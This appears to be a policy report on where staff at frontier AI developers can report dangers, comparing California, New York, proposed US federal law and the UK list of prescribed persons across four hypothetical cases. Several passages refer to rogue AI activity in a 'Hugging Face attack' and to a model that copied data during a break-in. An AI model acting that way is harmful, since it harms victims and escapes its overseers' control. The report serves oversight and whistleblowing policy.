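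Every large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The rule about this framework is useful because it can make a dangerous decision a breach. If the framework promises to pause training when a model reaches some level of ability, and managers carry on, the Attorney General can sue. But companies write the promises themselves, so they can keep them vague, or weaken them later if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

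California also has broader laws that might apply, such as its unfair competition law, which lets the Attorney General sue over unfair business practices even if no other statute forbids them. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider a company that ignores alarming results from cyberattack tests, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and misdescribes the results in public. They think a determined prosecutor might win a case after a disaster, but that it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An Attorney General who wanted to stop the release before anyone was hurt would have to quickly persuade a judge to accept a new legal argument.

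There is still a good case for using a law officer. California's voters elect the Attorney General separately from the Governor, so a Governor who wants to attract AI companies can't order the office to drop a report. The office can subpoena records, take a company to court, and use fraud and privacy laws that aren't specific to AI, which would help with Reports A and D. It also already exists. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models, and SB 53 passed a year later without such a board. Both an elected prosecutor and a regulator appointed by a governor may have political reasons to pursue or avoid a famous company.

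Expertise is a bigger problem than independence. Ganz and Koch wrote that AI expertise barely existed in California's government, although the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. One expert could read the pathogen tester's results and see why they were alarming, but probably couldn't repeat the tests. In an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, and a whistleblower charity's respondents are unlikely to be typical, but the result would be worrying even in a small group.

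### New York's two laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Developers must report a critical safety incident to this office within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours.

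The New York office is more like a regulator than anything in California. It can write rules and demand additional reports. Large developers must register with it before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and they pay its running costs, so it depends less on the state budget. But only the Attorney General can sue over most violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office "shall consider" sending incident reports to the Attorney General, which is slightly stronger than California's "may".

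The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the office, and an employee could do the same. The office must review reports from companies, but it only "may" review reports sent this way.

Staff have to use section 740 of New York's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*), which predates the RAISE Act and covers every industry. It is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths, and it covers former employees and individual contractors. Workers can report to almost any public body, including a member of Congress, a police officer or the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

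Unlike the Californian laws, it requires the worker to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes either that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The researcher in Report B fits the last exception, since her managers have seen the results and are continuing the training.

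A researcher in New York would therefore have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco who wasn't a covered employee, but she would have almost no guidance about whom to tell. The new office is the natural choice, but the RAISE Act doesn't require it to read Report B, which describes a danger rather than an incident. The Act's exemption from public disclosure covers incident reports and companies' risk assessments, but doesn't clearly cover her report.

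### The federal whistleblower bill

No federal statute gives private-sector staff general protection for reporting AI dangers. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would do so. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, and any security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. The table compares the bill with the state laws.

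| | California, SB 53 | California, section 1102.5 | New York, section 740 | S. 1792 (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees | All employees | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Danger without a breach | Only above the catastrophic threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities | Any government or law enforcement agency | Any public body | Regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, Congress |
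| Must the worker tell the employer first? | No | No | Usually | No |

Under the bill's text, as published by the U.S. Congress, a worker who wins her case would get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay, and her legal costs. Her employer couldn't use a contract to force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill would also protect people at outside firms, because it counts contractors and subcontractors as employers. For example, METR couldn't fire an evaluator for reporting OpenAI to the government, but the bill would not clearly stop OpenAI from ending its contract with METR in response.

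Bullock and Arnold thought in June 2025 that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. It had sponsors from both parties and no substantial opposition from industry. It was still pending in November 2026, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Chris Coons also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say it added protection for contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

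The Department of Labor would handle retaliation complaints under the existing procedure for aviation workers. It would ask whether the worker reasonably believed her report and whether the report contributed to her dismissal. Its role would be limited to retaliation, as it is for nuclear workers. The bill gives it no power to test a model, demand safety records or delay a release, and it has no particular knowledge of AI.

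No federal agency does for AI what the nuclear regulator does for reactors. The bill lets workers report to "the appropriate regulatory official" but doesn't say who that is. If the bill passed, a researcher could safely send her results to dozens of agencies and 535 members of Congress, but none of them would have to acknowledge her report, investigate it or keep her name confidential.

### Federal candidates

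The **Center for AI Standards and Innovation** (CAISI), the American technical institute, is part of the Commerce Department. Its staff are better placed than a prosecutor's staff to understand Report B. But CAISI can't give developers orders, and it is small. The spending package described in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) allowed it up to $10 million for testing and standards.

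Workers might not be protected if they report to CAISI. SB 53 refers to "a federal authority", which probably includes CAISI, and New York's list of public bodies certainly includes it. But S. 1792 refers to regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and CAISI is neither. The bill's sponsors could fix this by naming CAISI in the text.

The rest of the Commerce Department has shown more power than LawAI's analysis suggests. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. So the federal government can sometimes take a model off the market without first proving that the company did anything wrong. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis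 for the move, and a legal technology firm sued. Export controls also suit Report B poorly, because they govern who may obtain a technology and do not obviously let officials stop a company from training a model for its own use.

**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** acts against unfair and deceptive business practices in most industries, and it can demand documents. Report A could reasonably go to the FTC if customers had relied on the misleading score. To treat a danger as an unfair practice, the FTC generally has to show that substantial injury to consumers is likely, which is hard when the model is still in training and has no customers.

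The **Securities and Exchange Commission** (SEC) can act if a developer misled investors, and it is the only candidate that pays for successful tips. Bullock and Arnold put its total awards since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion. But its job is to protect investors, and its staff failed to understand a complaint about Madoff's trades, even though those were much closer to their usual work than a model's ability to attack a power grid.

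**Congressional committees.** A committee can look into any danger, whether or not it involves a breach of the law. It can issue subpoenas, question executives in public and write new laws, but it can't order a company to fix a model. S. 1792 names Congress as a recipient of reports, but LawAI warns that "federal authority" in SB 53 may not include members of Congress. Until S. 1792 passes, a covered employee in California who writes to her senator may therefore lack whistleblower protection.

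Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows some of what a committee can do. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September with 16 detailed questions and a demand for records by 1 October. He said that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted the inquiry and complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details. The questions covered policies and the handling of rogue AI activity, including matters that the private investigators had agreed not to examine.

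Control of congressional committees can also change after an election. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and their incoming leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. The House Democrats who asked OpenAI about the dismissed researchers were in the minority then, but from January their party's committee chairs can issue subpoenas. It isn't clear which committee would lead. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. A worker would also have to trust politicians and their staff with her name, and a committee that wants a public hearing has less reason than a regulator to keep her report confidential.

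**The security agencies.** The FBI is the obvious recipient for Report C, because it investigates espionage. An executive order in June 2026 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) a role in classified testing of frontier models. Developers submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners. These agencies can keep secrets and may soon have more expertise than CAISI, but some developers' staff would hesitate to report to an intelligence agency.

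### Reports A to D under American law

California's SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the company in Report A could argue that its statement was not about such risk. The five scores measure how well the model helps a human attacker, and SB 53 generally doesn't count human-directed attacks as catastrophic risk.

The evaluator's second argument is that a large developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments its framework requires, and may not mislead the public about whether it is following the framework. If the framework promised these tests, leaving out four of the five scores would probably break the law. Any employee could report that, and the Attorney General could demand the records and seek a penalty. The company could still defend its statement as reasonable and made in good faith. S. 1792 would be of limited help to the evaluator because it covers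 violations of federal law, not of SB 53. She would have to show a federal offence, such as deceiving customers, or connect the misleading score to a specific danger.

The researcher with Report B has a stronger claim to protection in California than in Europe. Her tests concern an attack without human help, and a long blackout could easily cause more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it. She tests models for dangerous abilities, so she is very likely a covered employee. SB 53 also stops her employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against her, although it has no provision on claims under federal trade secret law.

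The Attorney General could check whether the company has broken its own framework and whether its latest summary to the emergency office mentions the results. If the company has kept its promises, the Attorney General can only warn the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government. The Commerce Department might then try to restrict the model's release, but none of these bodies has a clear power to pause the training.

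The engineer with Report C is better off in the US than he would be in Europe, where a call to a counter-intelligence service might not be protected. He can call the FBI the same day, since copying a company's secrets for a foreign state is a federal crime. His complaint about the company's own security is harder to fit into Californian law. Contractors' access to the weights doesn't by itself threaten 50 lives, so he would have to explain what a thief might do with the model, or show that the company was ignoring the security practices in its framework, which must cover the protection of unreleased weights. S. 1792 fits his report almost exactly, because it would protect him for reporting a lapse that "could potentially allow" theft. He wouldn't have to prove that a theft had happened or estimate the harm.

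With Report D, the engineer should not assume that SB 53 required the company to report the break-in, because the California official thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. He can probably rely on section 1102.5 if he reasonably believes that the company broke another law, such as a data breach notification law. The Attorney General and the FBI could both demand the test logs. A congressional committee might be quicker to ask why the company said nothing. SB 53 does not require any of them to inform the victim, so he should ask them to do it.

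### Bills that would change the federal role

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would give real authority to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that, under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also considering a way for the government to block unsafe models, with a role for the federal courts. A body with these powers could act on Report B even if the company had broken no specific rule, because the question would be whether its precautions were reasonable. Reuters could not find out what "reasonable" would mean, and President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough.

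In the House, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report safety incidents, write plans for managing severe risks and accept reviews by independent verification organisations. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that also contained whistleblower protections. One of its authors, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

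Other proposals would change less for staff. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a testing framework and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the White House has considered an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises the American brokerage firms that fund it. Such a regulator could probably hire good technical staff, but an employee might doubt its independence from the companies that paid for it.

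Both the Senate proposal and the FRONTIER Act would also override some state law. The office of Obernolte's co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, says the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. By its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Whether its protection for reports of catastrophic risk would survive depends on the wording of the final bill. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry, and Californian staff could use it to report violations of the new federal rules to their Attorney General. But the Attorney General might no longer be able to sue the company over those violations, and would then have to pass the reports to whichever federal body Congress had chosen.

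## Where authority is scattered: the United Kingdom's existing regulators

A worker in London has to find the right body on a list of more than 60, each with its own subjects and none of which covers the development of AI models. In San Francisco, someone who doesn't know which agency to approach can at least try the state's Attorney General.

### The list of prescribed persons

The list is the schedule to *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*, which ministers amend from time to time. In the version that applied until June 2026, no entry mentions AI, the UK AI Security Institute or a technology minister. The government also publishes a plain-language version for workers, *Whistleblowing*, which has the same title as its guidance for recipients. The November 2025 edition of the workers' version has no entry for AI either.

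The *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026) took effect on 2 June 2026. It added some bodies to the list of prescribed persons and changed which reports others may receive. The changes probably don't include an entry for AI, because the government's note about them in *Whistleblowing* doesn't mention AI, and Britain still had no regulator for AI models. But anyone planning to use the list should check the amended Order first.

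One of the newly listed bodies regulates solicitors, as Legal Cheek's *Trainees and paralegals among law firm staff given extra protection* (2026) reported. Another, the Security Industry Authority, regulates private security companies, and its entry covers that existing work. The authority's *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026) describes a plan to extend the entry in 2027, when the authority takes on Martyn's Law, which is about protecting venues from terrorism. Ministers usually list a body because it already oversees a subject, and nobody in Britain oversees AI development.

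To check whether an existing body qualifies for a particular report:

1. Find the body in the current Order, including under an old name. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*. References to the Commissioner in UK law now mean the Commission, as ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025) explains. It still uses the initials ICO.
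2. Read the matters in the Order itself, because the plain-language version sometimes differs.
3. Decide which of those matters the report concerns.
4. Find out what the body could make the developer do. An entry on the list lets it receive protected disclosures but gives it no new powers.

### What the main entries cover

| Body | Matters in the Order before June 2026, in brief | Authority over model development |
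|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Compliance with data protection and freedom of information law | Yes, where training uses personal data |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Communications networks, broadcasting, and services under the Online Safety Act | Little, until the model is part of a regulated service |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Sales and services that harm consumers; competition | Little, except over claims made to customers |
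| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Safety of workers, and of the public where work endangers them, in the industries it polices | Doubtful |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial firms and markets, including companies under its listing rules | None over the model itself |
| Business Secretary | Fraud and other company misconduct, consumer safety, trade sanctions | Over the company's conduct, but not over a dangerous model as such |
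| Health Secretary | Protecting people in England from disease and other dangers to health | None |
| Energy Secretary | Security of the energy sector's networks and information systems | None |

The plain-language version omits consumer safety from the Business Secretary's entry, so a worker who read only that version would miss a possible recipient. It also makes the HSE's entry look wider than it is. In the Order, a report about public safety must concern an industry in which the HSE enforces the law, but the plain-language version lists these two conditions as separate bullet points, as if either were enough.

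This matters because local councils, not the HSE, generally enforce health and safety law in offices. Councils have their own entry on the British list, which covers anything that may affect the public's health and safety and arises from people's activities at work. Read literally, that includes training a dangerous model in a central London office. For some catastrophic risks, the best match on the list may therefore be a local council.

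The pathogen tester from the earlier example has a better option. She could argue that a model that helps people make a pathogen is a danger to health, and report it to the Health Secretary. The UK Health Security Agency accepts such reports on the minister's behalf. Its scientists could probably tell whether the model's instructions would work, but they could not stop the company from releasing the model in ten days.

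Any member of the House of Commons can receive a report about any matter that someone else on the list covers. The worker can write to an MP other than her own, such as one who follows AI. This route doesn't include members of the House of Lords. MPs therefore can't receive reports about AI matters that nobody else on the list covers.

### Reports A to D on the British list

| Report | Closest body | Reading the worker would need | What the body could do |
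|---|---|---|---|
| A: misleading results | CMA | The published score misled consumers about a service they pay for | Demand the other scores and fine the company |
| | Business Secretary | Hiding four scores is misconduct by a company | Investigate the company |
| B: dangerous model, no law broken | Local council, or possibly the HSE | Training the model is work that endangers the public | Inspect the office, and perhaps order the work to stop |
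| | Ofgem, the energy regulator | The danger relates to the supply of electricity | Warn the companies that run the grid |
| C: poorly secured weights | ICO | The same weak controls expose personal data | Investigate how the company protects that data |
| D: undisclosed break-in | ICO | The model copied personal data | Demand records, interviews and a technical report, and perhaps fine the company |

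Report D is the best fit. Data protection law already covers personal data taken without permission. Since 5 February 2026 the ICO has been able to request technical reports and compel witnesses to attend interviews, according to its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). An engineer could tell the ICO whom to interview. According to ITPro's *Reports*, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins, the ICO told Reuters that it was in regular contact with both companies and monitoring developments. But if the model in Report D copied only source code, the ICO would have no clear reason to act.

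Where Report A should go depends on who relied on the score. The CMA's entry covers harm to consumers, and someone who pays for a chatbot is not obviously worse off because the model can also help a hacker. A bank that chose the model because of its published safety results would have a better complaint, but banks are not consumers. The Business Secretary's entry may be the safer choice because "other misconduct" is a broad phrase. Reports under that entry go to an intelligence team at the Insolvency Service, which looks for fraudulent and badly run companies and has no obvious expertise in AI.

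Report B fits the list better than its subject suggests. A long blackout would endanger people's lives, so a researcher could reasonably think that her report falls within the council's entry. It might even describe a breach of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their work as far as is reasonably practicable. The Act also lets inspectors order a company to stop an activity that carries a risk of serious injury. But Parliament did not write these powers with AI in mind. The company would argue that a model in training endangers nobody until someone releases it, and a council would take a risk by testing the point in court against a frontier developer. The order would also be of little use if the computers training the model were in Texas.

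No body on the list is well suited to receive Report C. Model weights are not personal data, so the ICO could look at them only indirectly. The National Crime Agency investigates serious cybercrime, but its entry on the list covers only bribery, terrorism law and the laws on money laundering and the proceeds of crime. The police are not listed for computer crime, and neither MI5, the domestic security service, nor the National Cyber Security Centre is listed at all. The American engineer could call the FBI the same day, but a British colleague who called MI5 would be making a wider disclosure, which must meet the same stricter conditions as a disclosure to a newspaper. He would have a reasonable chance of meeting them, especially if he told his manager first, since calling MI5 about a suspected spy is sensible. He would still be less certain of protection than someone reporting to a body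 listed for their concern.

### Choosing the wrong body

According to the plain-language list, workers "must make sure" that they "have chosen the correct person or body", but the Employment Rights Act requires only that they reasonably believe the report falls within the body's remit and is true. A researcher who read the council's entry and wrongly concluded that it covered her report could still have full protection.

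The tribunal would look at why she believed it. She can support her case by naming the entry in the first line of her report and keeping a copy of the list as it stood that day. Choosing the FCA for Report B because a friend works there would be much harder to defend.

If her belief was unreasonable, her report has to satisfy the rules for wider disclosure instead. The mistake could also hurt her if she later goes wider, because an earlier report to a prescribed person can justify that only if it met the conditions for prescribed persons, and hers did not. An earlier report to her employer would count, so telling a manager first gives her some protection, but it also lets the company know who is worried.

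Writing to an MP also reduces the risk, because an MP can receive a report on any listed matter. The researcher needs only a reasonable belief that Report B belongs to the council, the HSE or Ofgem, and doesn't have to decide which. The MP can question ministers and pass the report to a regulator, but can't demand the company's records and may have no secure way of storing them.

A worker who makes a reasonable mistake about which regulator to tell can lose time even if she keeps her legal protection. Grant Thornton found that prescribed persons more often told workers to go elsewhere than forwarded reports outside their remit. Each time that happens, she has to choose again, and more officials know her name. The tester whose company plans a release in ten days may not reach the right regulator before then.

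### London staff of American developers

The protection applies to people who work in Great Britain, including those whose employer is American. Northern Ireland has separate legislation. In *Lawson v Serco* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the Act's protection against unfair dismissal ordinarily covers someone who is working in Great Britain when dismissed. The Act applies whatever law governs the contract, so an engineer at a developer's London office should have protection even if her contract specifies Californian law. Someone who normally works in San Francisco and is visiting London for a week probably would not be protected.

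Her position is weaker if the parent company punishes her, because the Act mainly restrains the employer, its other workers and people acting on its behalf. She may work for a British subsidiary but receive much of her pay in the American parent's shares, and it is less clear what she could do if the parent refused to let her keep or sell them. This is a realistic possibility, since Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI was over equity.

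A report to an American official also counts as a wider disclosure under British law. If the London engineer reported to California's Attorney General, who can sue the company under SB 53, she couldn't count on Californian employment law to protect someone working abroad. Reporting to the officials with the most authority over her company may therefore be her least safe option.

British regulators' reach over American companies varies. In February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab, the American owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 over children's data. In the same month it opened formal investigations into X and xAI over the Grok model. This suggests that a foreign headquarters does not by itself prevent the ICO from acting. A council inspector would find it much harder to see test results held in San Francisco.

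### What regulators told Parliament

Three of the regulators described their authority over AI to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, uncorrected transcript, 2026). Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said its powers over AI are "at the deployment and use-case level", within the sectors Parliament has given it. William Malcolm of the ICO claimed wider authority for his regulator, from the training of a model to the apps people put on their phones, wherever somebody processes personal data.

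These answers leave a gap at model development. Ofcom's authority begins when a model becomes part of a service it regulates, and the CMA's mostly begins when a company sells something. The model in Report B has no customers and belongs to no sector. The ICO can act earlier, but only to check whether the company used people's data lawfully, and a model trained on lawful data could still be capable of attacking a power grid.

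The committee's chair asked whether anything fell outside the regulators' remits. Breeze replied that nothing immediately came to mind, because the other two regulators cover the whole economy, but he mentioned "edge cases" such as AI chatbots that don't fit squarely within online safety law. The third witness, Mary-Ann Stephenson, chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the law against discrimination. The committee was looking at human rights, so it isn't surprising that nobody raised a danger like the one in Report B at that point. Breeze's answer is still a reason to be cautious about asking regulators to find the gaps between them, since each one sees the problems that come to it.

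Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI to medicines and asked whether any of the three regulators could refuse approval for a new AI product. None could. Companies must consult the ICO before some risky uses of personal data, but Malcolm said it had "no veto as such".

The regulators' resources differ greatly. Ofcom has about 100 technology experts, including (or perhaps as well as) about 60 in AI and machine learning. The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which Stephenson described as a 35 percent cut over ten years, and only a small increase is expected. Malcolm said that the ICO could always do more with more money, but has to focus on where it can have the most effect.

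Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that the regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single powerful regulator. Breeze and Stephenson were more tentative in their first answers, and both called it a live debate. Breeze wanted any coordinating body to delegate to Ofcom the issues Ofcom understands, and Stephenson wanted the government to begin by paying existing regulators to work together. These are reasonable views, but regulators have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs. The committee wasn't persuaded that existing law was enough and later called for a new AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

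The ICO, Ofcom, the CMA and the FCA coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which was set up in 2020. The forum is not a prescribed person, so a worker can't send it a report and leave the members to decide who should deal with it. The HSE, the councils and Ofgem, which are the closest matches for Report B, are not members.

### The case for relying on existing regulators

The British government prefers to have existing regulators regulate AI according to how people use it. The UK AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models under voluntary agreements. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He would consider legislation if the voluntary system stopped protecting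 the public.

A good argument for handling staff reports the same way is that the entries for councils, the Health Secretary and the Business Secretary are broad, so someone can already receive most reports of danger to people without a new law. That recipient often knows a lot about the sector where the harm would occur. Ofgem, for example, understands the electricity grid better than any AI regulator would, and could help grid operators prepare for an attack whether or not anyone can control the model.

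Existing regulators already have considerable expertise in AI. Ofcom alone has more AI specialists than the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had staff when enforcement began, although Ofcom's specialists spend their time on other work. A regulator that can't judge a report could ask the institute for advice. A new regulator would take years to build, and it would have the same trouble as existing ones in inspecting computers in the United States.

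This argument works quite well for Report D and, if consumers or investors were misled, for Report A. The ICO and the CMA have real powers, and in these cases they would have a breach of the law to investigate. Neither case needs a regulator that specialises in frontier models, provided somebody helps with the technical evidence.

Report B is a harder test. Suppose the researcher sends it to the council. An officer has to recognise that the report is serious, although the council has never received anything like it. The council has no duty under the Order to pass it on, so the officer also has to think of the AI Security Institute and find a secure way to send it. The institute then has to ask the company for access to a model that is still in training, and the company can refuse. If the company agrees and the tests confirm the danger, the institute can tell a minister, who can ask the company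 to stop. Training could continue even if everyone in this chain behaved sensibly, because nobody after the council has the power to give an order, and the council's own power is untested.

The voluntary access has already failed once, for reasons unrelated to the companies. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing new American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October 2026 the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If a worker had reported a concern about one of those models during the block, the government's best experts might have been unable to examine the model.

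Independence is another difficulty, because the regulators now have a duty to consider economic growth as well as safety. The two plainly could conflict in Report B, since pausing the training might drive away a large investor. Malcolm told the committee that they need not be in tension, and he may be right about most data protection work. The last Information Commissioner, John Edwards, also resigned in June 2026 after a workplace investigation into his behaviour, and in November ICO (2026) announced an independent review of its culture and governance. The review concerns how the ICO treats its own staff, not how it handles reports from outside, but the news may make an engineer less willing to give it her name.

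Narayan announced further plans in October, including changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, which might help with Report D. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. Incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, the likely victims, and not to the companies whose models attack them.

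In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Chris Holmes, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for AI legislation, argues that many regulators without AI expertise amount in practice to "no competent regulator at all". He is too harsh on the ICO, which could do a lot with Report D. He is closer to the truth about Report B, because several bodies could lawfully receive the researcher's results but none has clear authority to act on them. More cooperation among the listed regulators would not help much with Report C, because the bodies that deal with spies are not on the list.

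## Choosing a recipient when no regulator has authority

British ministers can add a body to the list of prescribed persons without a new Act of Parliament. This would protect the researcher in Report B, or the pathogen tester, when she writes to that body, but it would not give the body any power over her employer.

A government in this position has six main options, and most of them give up some power to start sooner. The start dates are rough estimates for Britain.

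| Option | Legal step | Earliest likely start | What it could do with Reports A to D | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend an existing regulator's entry | Order | A few months | Investigate C and D if the right body receives them; little for B | The body may receive reports that it has no authority to pursue |
| Name a minister | Order | A few months | Receive and refer all four | The minister may not want to hear about B |
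| Name the AI Security Institute | Order, probably in a minister's name | A few months | Receive, assess and refer all four, if developers cooperate | It depends on developers and ministers |
| Create a frontier AI regulator | Act of Parliament | 2028 | All five jobs, if Parliament grants the powers | Delay, and limited reach abroad |
| Create a general whistleblowing office | Act, or an order for a simple forwarding service | 2028, or 2027 for forwarding | Receive all four and refer A, C and D | It has nobody to send B to |
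| Name an interim recipient with a referral duty | Order and a published commitment; an Act to make the duty binding | A few months | Receive, assess and refer all four | It may become permanent |

### What a minister's order can do

The Secretary of State designates prescribed persons by order, according to *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, the government's guidance for recipients. Parliament doesn't have to vote for the order, although either House can annul it. Ministers normally wait at least 21 days after presenting such an order before bringing it into force. Drafting the order and preparing the chosen body would take longer.

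Recipients do not have to be regulators. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*, a minister told Parliament in February 2026 that "many prescribed persons are regulators", which implies that some are not.

Members of Parliament are the clearest precedent. *Whistleblowing*, the plain-language list, says workers can also report to their MP or, in Scotland, their member of the Scottish Parliament. MPs have no inspectors, so by including them the government has already accepted that a recipient can be useful just by hearing a report and raising it with someone else.

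MPs can receive reports only on matters that another entry covers, so once ministers list any body for dangers from AI development, all 650 MPs can receive reports about those dangers too. If the listed body ignored Report B, the researcher could take it to an MP without meeting the conditions for wider disclosure. Developers would probably object, with some justification, that an MP's office is a poor place to keep instructions for attacking a power grid.

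An order can't widen the kinds of wrongdoing that a worker may report, because the Act itself lists them. This matters most for Report C, since the theft of model weights threatens national security more obviously than anyone's health or safety. The government is asking whether the list covers AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026). The question is part of a wider consultation on whistleblowing law that opened on 12 October 2026 and closes on 8 January 2027. The government is expected to respond later in 2027, according to Littler's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026).

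The government may also drop the rule that a worker who reports to a prescribed person must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026). Reporting to a prescribed person would then be almost as easy as reporting to an employer. The change would do little for the researcher in Report B until an entry clearly covered her report.

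### Extending an existing regulator's entry

This option works best where a body already has authority over a problem that is missing from its entry on the list, as with the National Crime Agency and computer crime. If ministers added computer crime to the agency's entry, the engineer in Report C could tell it about the suspicious account, and the engineer in Report D could tell it about the break-in. Both would have the protection that comes with reporting to a prescribed person, and the agency already has investigators who can obtain evidence.

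The agency would be looking for a criminal, so it might take little interest in whether the developer should have given hundreds of contractors access to the weights. Even so, ministers could make this small change now, whatever they decide about AI regulation.

Report B is harder. Ministers could extend Ofcom's entry to cover dangers from the development of AI models, and its AI specialists could understand the researcher's results. But an order can't extend Ofcom's authority to models still in training. A statutory regulator can generally spend time and money only on the functions Parliament gave it, so Ofcom's lawyers might doubt whether it could investigate Report B. Ofcom would probably send the report to the AI Security Institute, adding a step for the researcher.

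Report A has a milder form of the same difficulty. The Competition and Markets Authority can already pursue a misleading claim that harms consumers. A wider entry would let the authority hear from an evaluator whose company misled only the public or a business customer, but would not necessarily let it act on the claim.

### Naming a minister

Several ministers are already on the list, and they rely on specialist staff to handle reports. In September 2025 the government added contact details for the Insolvency Service's intelligence team to the Business Secretary's entry, according to govukdiff (2025), a site that tracks changes to government web pages. A minister responsible for AI could rely on the institute in the same way.

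A minister can do some things that a regulator can't. On the last weekend of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and pressed them about the pace of AI progress, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. No British official has clear authority to pause the training in Report B, so a call like that may be the strongest response available. A minister can also send Report C to MI5 within the hour, ask the American government for help, or put a new law before Parliament.

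IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A serious staff report could therefore reach the people who would have to decide how to respond.

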